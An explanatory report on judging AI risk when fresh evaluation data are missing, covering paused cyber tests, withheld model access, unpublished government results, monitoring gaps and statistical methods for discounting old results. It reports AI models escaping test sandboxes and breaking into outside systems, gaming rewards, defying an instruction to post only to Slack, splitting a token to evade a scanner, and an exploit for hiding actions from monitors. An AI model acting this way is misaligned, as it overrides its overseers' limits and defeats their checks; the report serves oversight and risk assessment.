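# Forecasting AI risk when fresh evaluation data are unavailable

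## What safety judgements rest on and how the data stop

A safety judgement about an AI system is an assessor's stated conclusion about how likely the system is to cause a given harm, or whether it has crossed a given threshold. The assessor may work for the company that built the system, a government institute or an independent testing organisation. In each case, the judgement rests mostly on evaluations and monitoring data. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Monitoring data are records of how a system behaves in actual use, collected continuously or by sampling.

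A data gap is a period in which an assessor cannot obtain the new evaluation or monitoring data needed for a safety judgement. Several such gaps began in 2026, some lasting days and others months, while companies kept releasing models.

### From test to decision

The usual sequence is easiest to follow in cybersecurity, where most of the 2026 gaps arose. Before Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, releases a model, it tests the model on "capture-the-flag" challenges. In a fictional scenario, the model has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic began with 40 such challenges in February 2025, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and has since added tests of whether a model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities. For these runs, the company switches off the filters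 used in the public product to measure the underlying model.

Other tests examine what a model tends to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes putting several models through simulated cyber exercises to see whether they would break out of their sandbox (the sealed computing environment in which a test runs) and attack other systems. A second language model invented the result of every action. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of safeguards. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal testing unit, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two vulnerabilities. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent, they got past its protections about half the time.

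Somebody then has to compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development. Test scores do not always settle whether a model has reached a threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical cybersecurity level for its model Astra, and had placed Astra at that level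 by 1 September.

The developer may then release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or pause work on it. Monitoring is meant to catch what the tests missed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company now uses inside its own research operation. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models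 it monitors, which partly explains why companies have not monitored everything.

An assessor who works through this sequence faces three questions: what the model could do when it was tested, what the current model can do, and what it or its successors will do later. An evaluation covers only the first, for one version of the model with one set of tools. Developers keep training their models between tests, and even a little training can matter. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to show signs of gaming its rewards during that time. When tests are frequent, an assessor can treat the latest result as a good enough description of the current model. Once the tests stop, the last result is still true of the model that was tested, but the assessor has to infer what the current model can do, and has to rely on inference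 even more for future models.

The data stopped in five ways in 2025 and 2026, which differ considerably in who lost the information. An outside assessor can lack data that the developer has.

### Tests suspended because testing became dangerous

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own records. It began on 23 July, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It eventually searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

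Anthropic later said it had paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal evaluations. By 31 August it had restarted both, with new controls. It gave no restart dates, so outsiders know only that the longer pause lasted no more than 39 days.

During the pause, no one received new cyber results on unreleased models, including Anthropic and its outside testing partners. But Anthropic still had the transcripts of its past runs, and it used the pause to run automated monitors over those from recent internal runs. The public had the company's summary and a promise of one redacted transcript. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, was in talks about a review with access to all the transcripts.

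OpenAI's July suspension was broader, and the data returned in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused inference (running a trained model) for its frontier models in research clusters, wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. This stopped most tests of what a model can do as an agent, because those tests involve letting the model act. OpenAI restored a limited route for running code fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining workloads one by one, prioritising safety and alignment work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still waiting.

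The September pause was shorter. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a hole in OpenAI's network filtering and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI planned to resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences with further attacks.

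OpenAI's pause mostly ended on 1 October. The company announced this on 23 October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "internal inference of our frontier models". That sentence does not mention evaluations. They probably restarted on the same day, since running an evaluation is a form of inference, but OpenAI did not say so.

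Inside OpenAI, the gap lasted about 11 days and was only partial. The company still collected some evaluation data during the pause by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them do so. OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened, so an outsider relying on the announcement would have thought the gap three times as long as it was.

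The two companies' pauses also differed in scope. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing together, so the affected models were not changing while nobody tested them. Anthropic's account of the summer mentions a pause only in its higher-risk training environments, so its unreleased models may have kept changing during the weeks without outside cyber tests. In all of these cases the tests stopped because something had gone wrong. When the cause of a gap is linked to the level of risk in this way, the gap is informative, meaning that the absence of data is itself evidence about the risk.

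### Access refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, usually before their release. OpenAI calls its arrangements with AISI and CAISI voluntary agreements, so it could decline to provide models for testing.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it, the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to comparable US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that, by Anthropic's account at the time of release, no organisation outside the US had access.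 The reason is not on the record. Unnamed UK officials told the Financial Times of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, and Anthropic had not replied to ITPro's questions when the article appeared.

The case of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, is weaker evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* repeats a Politico story, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This seems to conflict with the UK government's public statement that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, but both can be true if US authorities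 tested Astra first. An assessor should still record the Mythos 5.1 refusal as established and the Opus 5.5 refusal as reported.

In the Mythos 5.1 case, AISI lost the data, and so did the British ministers and outside readers who rely on its findings. Anthropic kept its own results, and if the Financial Times is right, so did US testers. An excluded institute could wait and test the public version of a model, where there is one, but this would recover only part of what it lost. Anthropic's generally released models ship with filters that block prohibited cyber activity, whereas cyber evaluators normally work with those filters reduced to see the model's underlying capabilities.

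### Results not published

CAISI, the main US government body that tests models before release, published assessments until June 2026, when administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the government implemented a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, attributes the instruction to people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work, but her quoted remarks neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

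The halt in publication is better established than the order behind it. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* stated, without attributing the claim to a source, that the unit had stopped publishing its research. By then the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader, so the head of its parent institute was filling in. The same article reports, based on two former officials who would not give their names, that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to answer informally to a White House office.

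This gap affects the public, independent researchers and any foreign government that relied on the reports, but it may not affect the US government. In June, sources told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. Developers may also receive findings about their own products, as OpenAI did when CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent. After five months without published reports, outsiders cannot tell how much testing continues, because they cannot distinguish unpublished results from tests that never took place. CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has been losing staff.

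### The test reaches its ceiling

A test can also go on running, with full access and prompt publication, and still stop telling anyone what they want to know. The clearest case is METR's measurement of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. METR establishes how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

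P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β, a positive number, sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the fraction is one half, which is what makes *h* the 50% horizon.

To estimate *h* precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. A very capable model fails too few tasks, so its results still exclude a low value of *h* but can fit 20 hours about as well as 60. METR had this problem in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

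Nobody, including METR, has the missing time-horizon estimate, and Anthropic could not get it by running the same tasks itself. The tasks do give a lower bound, which lets an assessor tell whether a model has passed eight hours. Telling whether it has passed 40 hours will require longer tasks. Developers have other tests and can watch their models at work every day, so they are better placed than outsiders to estimate how far a model exceeds the lower bound.

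### Monitoring that does not cover the activity

The incidents that led Anthropic to stop its cyber evaluations began in April 2026. Nobody at the company noticed until late July, because its monitoring did not properly cover the environments where they happened. Anthropic had built up oversight of its own staff's use of AI agents, but it says this work missed evaluations, especially those in environments that outside partners ran. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

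Random sampling can easily miss rare events. If a reviewer examines a random fraction *f* of all runs, and *k* runs contain the behaviour, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs. Anthropic has not published the fraction it sampled, but if it were 10%, to pick an illustrative figure, the chance of missing all six would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. Two of the incidents consisted of a single run, and each would have a 90% chance of being missed. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises the behaviour on seeing it.

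At the time, neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular knew this, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. A review could recover the facts three months later only because the transcripts had been kept. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the runs continuously and to end any that goes out of bounds.

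OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring. Before the summer it focused monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Wider monitoring can still miss actions. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system from earlier in the year. Among other weaknesses, they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

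## Finding out what is missing and what the reason for the gap says

When data stop, the assessor first has to work out which parts of the last safety judgement depended on them. A judgement usually combines several claims, so the assessor lists each claim, the data that supported it, when and on which version of the model those data were collected, and which of them are no longer being collected. The table shows such a list for an invented model whose developer suspended outside cyber tests on 1 July.

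| Claim | Supporting data | Date and version | What has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a severe cyberattack unaided | Outside tests with filters off | 20 May, version 1 | All outside cyber tests, since 1 July |
| It gives novices little help with biological weapons | The developer's biology tests | 12 June, version 2 | Nothing |
| The public product's filters block most prohibited requests | Staff attacks on the filters | Monthly, current version | Nothing |
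| Few users attempt large-scale misuse | Monitoring of public use | Continuous, current version | Nothing |

The suspension affects only the cyber claim, and the other three claims are still supported. But the version column shows that the evidence for the cyber claim was already out of date. The outside testers examined version 1, and the developer had moved to version 2 by 12 June, so nobody had tested the newer version's cyber abilities even before the suspension. An assessor who dated the gap from 1 July would put its start almost three weeks too late.

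The conclusion that "the safeguards are strong enough for what this model can do" depends on both the cyber claim and the filter claim, so fresh evidence about the filters cannot make up for stale evidence about the model. How much the stale evidence matters depends on the decision. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) define a shortfall of evidence as evidence that supports less confidence than a given decision requires. In the invented case, the developer might still be justified in selling the filtered product, because the filter tests and the monitoring continue. The justification for giving a partner a version without filters would rest almost entirely on the cyber claim.

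It also helps to record who produced each set of data and whether anyone else can check it. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logged every case in which a clinician overrode it, and kept records that an outsider could audit. The other has only the accuracy figure, so the claims it can defend are much more limited.

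Assessors will often have to reconstruct the list of claims themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers make uneven use of model cards and system cards, the documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits. It also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

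### Why the data are missing

An assessor needs to know why data are missing to tell whether the gap is informative. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. Statisticians still use his distinctions, under names that are easy to misread.

Data are "missing completely at random" (MCAR) when their chance of going missing is unrelated to their values. The textbook passage *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. A power cut that wiped out a week of AI test results would be similar.

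Data are "missing at random" (MAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but if the analyst knows which surface was used, the failures give no information about the weights. Similarly, suppose an institute retests only models that scored above some level last time. The models it skips are probably weaker, but the assessor already knows that from their earlier scores, so the lack of a retest adds no information.

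Data are "missing not at random" (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens when a scale fails more often under heavy objects, or when a developer is more likely to withhold a result if it shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Bayes' rule shows why a gap is informative only when the data are missing not at random. If *T* means that the model has crossed the threshold and *S* means that no result has appeared, then

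P(*T* | *S*) / P(not *T* | *S*) = [P(*S* | *T*) / P(*S* | not *T*)] × [P(*T*) / P(not *T*)]

All the probabilities are conditional on the observed facts. The first bracket is the ratio of the probability of a gap if the model has crossed the threshold to the probability of a gap if it has not. If the gap is unrelated to the missing value, given those facts, the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is 1, and the odds do not change.

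Suppose a model has a 10% prior chance of having crossed the threshold, and its developer would withhold the results 60% of the time if it had and 20% of the time if it had not. Out of 100 such models, 10 have crossed, and 6 of those have unpublished results. Of the 90 that have not crossed, 18 have unpublished results. So 6 of the 24 models with unpublished results have crossed, and learning that a model's results are unpublished raises the chance from 10% to 25%. If a blanket order stops all publication, the chance stays at 10%, because all 100 results are missing and 10 of those models have crossed.

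The two withholding rates affect the estimate only through their ratio. Rates of 90% and 30% would also give 25%, while 30% and 20% would give about 14%. An assessor who raises the estimate when results are withheld must also lower it when they are published. Of the 76 models with published results, 4 have crossed, so about 5% is the right estimate for someone who knows that a report is out but has not yet read it.

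The assessor often does not know whether a blanket order exists. With a 50% chance that one does, the chance of silence is 80% if the model has crossed the threshold and 60% if it has not, so silence raises the estimate only from 10% to about 13%. This is below the midpoint between 10% and 25% because silence is also evidence that the order exists.

### Why the record cannot settle the reason

The withholding rates cannot be calculated from the published results. In the example, an outsider sees 72 published results below the threshold, 4 above it, and 24 gaps. Developers may be withholding bad news, with 6 of the 24 missing models having crossed the threshold. The same counts fit equally well if developers withhold 24% of results regardless of what they show, and only about 1 of the 24 has crossed.

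Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any fitted model in which the gaps depend on the missing values, there is another in which they do not and which fits the observed data exactly as well. The second model keeps everything the first implies about the observed data and the pattern of gaps, and replaces only its assumption about the missing values. The two models therefore disagree only about the missing values, which are what the assessor wants to know. Statistical tests for such dependence exist, but their results hold only if the analyst has assumed the right form for it.

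A medical example in *Nonignorable missing data* shows how much a result can depend on such an assumption. About 12% of a set of blood pressure readings are missing, and the example assumes that a systolic pressure of 100 accounts for 5.8% of the missing readings, against 1.5% of the recorded ones. This implies that 35% of the readings at that pressure are missing. Nobody could confirm the 5.8% by studying the recorded readings.

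An assessor therefore has to estimate the withholding rates from the rules the data holder works under, what it did with earlier results, and when it decided to withhold. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about the causes of the gap or running what-if analyses. In the example, an assessor who could only place the ratio between 1 and 3 would report a range of 10% to 25%.

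### The argument that silence means bad news

Two economists made a much stronger argument from silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, so the seller does best to disclose the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

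Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer that stays silent about a threshold has crossed it. In the worked example, the withholding rates would be 100% for developers that had crossed the threshold and 0% for those that had not, so silence would raise the chance of a crossing from 10% to 100%.

The conclusion holds only if many conditions are met. The seller must have the information, and buyers must know this. Statements must be truthful and checkable, and making them must cost almost nothing. Buyers must also be able to tell when the seller is withholding something, which in Milgrom's model amounts to being able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." A seller with good news must be free to announce it and must benefit from doing so.

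A legal order removes the seller's freedom to disclose. Buyers can no longer reason that a seller with a fuller box would have said so, because the order silences that seller too. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that the argument also fails when buyers are unsure what the seller knows, since a silent seller may have nothing to report.

The cost of disclosure weakens the inference but doesn't remove it. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, buyers pay for the number they expect, and proving the count costs as much as 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples will then keep quiet, and buyers will expect about 10 in an unlabelled box. Buyers can still infer that such a box holds few apples, but not that it is empty. Running and documenting an AI evaluation costs far more than counting apples, and a small developer may skip it for that reason alone.

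Security limits are harder to classify. A rule that keeps all cyber results secret works like a blanket order. But a developer may also withhold specific details because they would help attackers, and a more capable model produces more such details. The gap is then linked to the level of risk, so an assessor can treat it as informative without suspecting bad faith.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. That is a sensible way to read a launch announcement that lists a few safety results chosen by the developer.

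People tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Assessors of AI systems rarely get such feedback, because withheld results seldom come out later.

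### What this implies for the gaps of 2026

METR's missing time-horizon estimates are the clearest informative gap: the figures are missing because they are high, and nobody has withheld anything.

To someone who knows only that OpenAI stopped testing in July, the stop is a sign of trouble. But an assessor who has already raised the risk estimate because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face would be counting the same evidence twice by raising it again because the break-in led OpenAI to suspend the tests. A pause would be further evidence if a company prolonged it because of something it had found but not published, so it helps to ask why the pause lasted as long as it did.

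CAISI's halt looks most like the blanket order. If the reported instruction covered all of its assessments, reassuring and alarming reports alike would have gone unpublished, so the unit's silence about a particular model leaves the estimate unchanged. It is also unclear how much the unit still tests, which further weakens any inference from its silence. A developer's silence about findings it has received from the unit is different, because its agreement may allow it to publish them.

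The refusal to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 is hard to interpret. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the US had access, which suggests a rule about location. Such a rule would leave the estimate unchanged. But the refusal broke with Anthropic's earlier practice, and the change could reflect company policy, government pressure or something about the model, so an assessor can justify a range at most. For Opus 5.5, a standing US policy of testing every new frontier model first would count as a blanket rule, if the unnamed official described it correctly.

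Gaps in monitoring can be any of the three kinds. If a company reviews a random sample of transcripts, the rest are missing completely at random. If it leaves out runs it considers low-risk, as OpenAI did before the summer, an assessor can allow for this by treating those runs separately, provided the company says which they were. The exploit that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring is more worrying because the hidden actions could have been the ones the monitors were looking for, in which case a clean log would have been weak evidence of good behaviour.

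### Questions for whoever holds the data

Some questions about a gap cost almost nothing to answer and reveal nothing dangerous, such as whether a decision to withhold came before the result. A refusal to answer one of these comes closer to meeting Grossman's conditions than silence about the result itself, so an assessor can reasonably give it more weight. The assessor should ask:

- Does the result exist, or did nobody run the test?
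- Which version of the model did the test cover, with which tools and safeguards, and has the model had further training since?
- Who decided to stop, refuse or withhold, and did they know the result at the time? A decision made before anyone knew the result is less likely to depend on it.
- Does the same rule apply to every model and to favourable results? Can you name a favourable result that it has kept back?
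- If a law, contract or security rule prevents publication, which one is it, and does it also forbid a yes-or-no answer about the threshold?
- Can someone independent of the team that produced the data examine them and confirm your summary? Srivastava and Sah do not count evidence as verifiable if only its producer vouches for it.
- Have you kept the transcripts and logs?
- What has to happen before the data resume, and will you announce it on the day?

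## Deciding how much older test results still count

An assessor who cannot get new data usually still has an old result. The simplest way to use it is carry-forward, which means assuming the last measured value still holds. This is reasonable when the current system matches the tested one in every respect that could affect the result. The assessor therefore has to compare the two systems before deciding how much weight to give the old result.

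### Checking whether an old result transfers

The comparison starts with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training changes them even when the model keeps its name. The UK's AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview a month apart. Each attacked the same cyber range, a simulated network for such tests. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10.

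With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally able, the later one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. An assessor who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should now be about 90% confident that the later checkpoint was better. Applying the earlier 30% to the newer version would therefore probably have underestimated it, although the results do not prove that the success rate doubled in a month.

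A model's results also depend on its tools and its agent software, which passes the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and keeps track of its progress. The same weights can achieve more with better agent software or with a web browser that the tested version lacked. The computing budget for each task limits how long a model can work and how often it can retry. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A test that allowed only one attempt would have had a 95% chance of recording a failure.

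OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which old tests were a poor guide to a model's behavior. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by the company's staff, the model did things that the pre-deployment tests had not caught. Once, it was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that step. Another time, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when its program ran.

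A test that ended after half an hour could not have caught an escape that took an hour. Checking actions one at a time could also have missed the trick with the token, since each step can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access on that basis, but a replay is imperfect evidence because the model does not always misbehave in the same way.

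Test results for safeguards also become outdated when the developer changes the filters, and sometimes even when the developer changes nothing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that outsiders may find new methods of attack or build better agent software, so a developer may have to update its safeguards even if the model's abilities stay the same. The mix of users can also change, so a low rate of attempted misuse among a few approved partners is a poor guide to the rate after a public release.

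An old result may also have been wrong from the start. A software bug may have stopped the model early, the model may have refused a task it could do, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. An assessor can often check for these faults without fresh evaluation data, using only the old transcripts. If the test was invalid, the assessor should drop the result, however recent it is.

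### Relying on the assessment of an earlier model

Developers face the same problem when they release a model that closely resembles an older one. In its addendum on GPT-5.1, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were "largely the same" as those it described for GPT-5, and gave updated baseline safety metrics for the new versions. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the October 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra.

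The European Union has detailed rules on when a developer may do this. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) set them out in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was set to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

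If a developer has already assessed a model, the Code does not require it to repeat any part of that assessment that is "still appropriate". For a different model, the Code has a stricter provision for "similarly safe or safer" models, which the developer applies separately to each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". Either it was on the market before the chapter was published, or the developer has put it through the full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the older model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, and about any other model for which they have everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.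 There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the older model's risk is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After working through the possible risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
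3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. In return, it can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk before release, and it does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the new model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip updating that report every six months.

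The provision covers most of the transfer checks, but it has two weaknesses. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. The Code also does not explicitly say whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next one. The requirement for a full assessment suggests it cannot. If it could, a series of minor gains might add up to a large one without triggering a full assessment.

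Light-weight benchmarks may also miss the abilities that matter most. An attack range like AISI's is a demanding test, so a developer comparing the two Mythos checkpoints under this provision might never have run it. If it had, the difference between 6 successes and 3 would have been hard to explain as a negligible margin of error.

During a gap, a developer can properly apply the provision only if it continues some testing, because it needs benchmark scores for the new model. The reference model's status has no expiry date, but if the model loses that status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious flaw in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

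### What now prompts a new test

Early developer frameworks tied new tests to growth in training compute or to a number of months. Both are easy to measure, but a model can gain a new tool or a better agent program without any training, and months of work can change one model far more than another. Current rules rely mainly on events. The Code requires a developer to update its report, and the full assessment behind it, when something has materially undermined the case that the risk is acceptable. Its examples are:

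- one of the conditions that the developer itself listed as invalidating the case has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per task;
- the model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
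- new developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have materially improved.

The last two can apply to a model that nobody has altered. A developer that deliberately changes a model on the market must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The Code still lists compute and time among the possible triggers for lighter tests between full assessments. A developer must also update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

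OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, has similar but more loosely worded triggers for an update. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed". OpenAI's exception applies if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and it leaves out tendencies and tools. OpenAI also commits only to deciding every six months whether an update is needed. The framework does list changes in use among the reasons for an update at any time. It is a public summary, so OpenAI's internal rules may be closer to the Code.

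OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risk has changed. Stelling and colleagues found similar discretion across the industry. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. They noted that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

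OpenAI's triggers may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version published between 7 October and 9 November.

A retesting trigger is useful to an assessor even when nobody can run the new test, because it marks the date on which the old evidence lost some of its value. The assessor then needs a way to decide how much value it lost.

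### Putting a number on the discount

Statisticians have a method for this, the power prior, which they use mainly to bring data from earlier clinical trials into the analysis of a new one. It starts from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the quantity of interest, such as the rate at which a safeguard fails, and let *D*₀ be the old data. If the old data still count in full, then

p(θ | *D*₀) ∝ L(θ | *D*₀) × π(θ)

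Here π(θ) is the prior, which expresses what the assessor believed before seeing the data, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the old data for each possible value of θ. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The power prior raises the likelihood to a discount weight *a* between 0 and 1:

p(θ | *D*₀, *a*) ∝ L(θ | *D*₀)^*a* × π(θ)

At *a* = 1 the old data count in full, and at *a* = 0 only the prior remains. Suppose the old data consist of *n* independent tests with *x* failures, so their likelihood is proportional to θ^*x* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *x*). Raising it to the power *a* multiplies both exponents by *a*, which gives the likelihood of *an* tests with *ax* failures. A weight of 0.25 therefore treats 300 tests as if they were 75, with the same proportion of failures.

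Suppose a developer attacked its safeguards 300 times and none of the attacks got through. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the result is proportional to (1 − θ)^(300*a*). The probability that the failure rate is at most *u* is then

P(θ ≤ *u*) = 1 − (1 − *u*)^(300*a* + 1)

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *u* gives the 95% upper bound:

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/(300*a* + 1))

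| Discount weight | Tests it is equivalent to | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 75 | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 17% |
| 0 | 0 | 95% |

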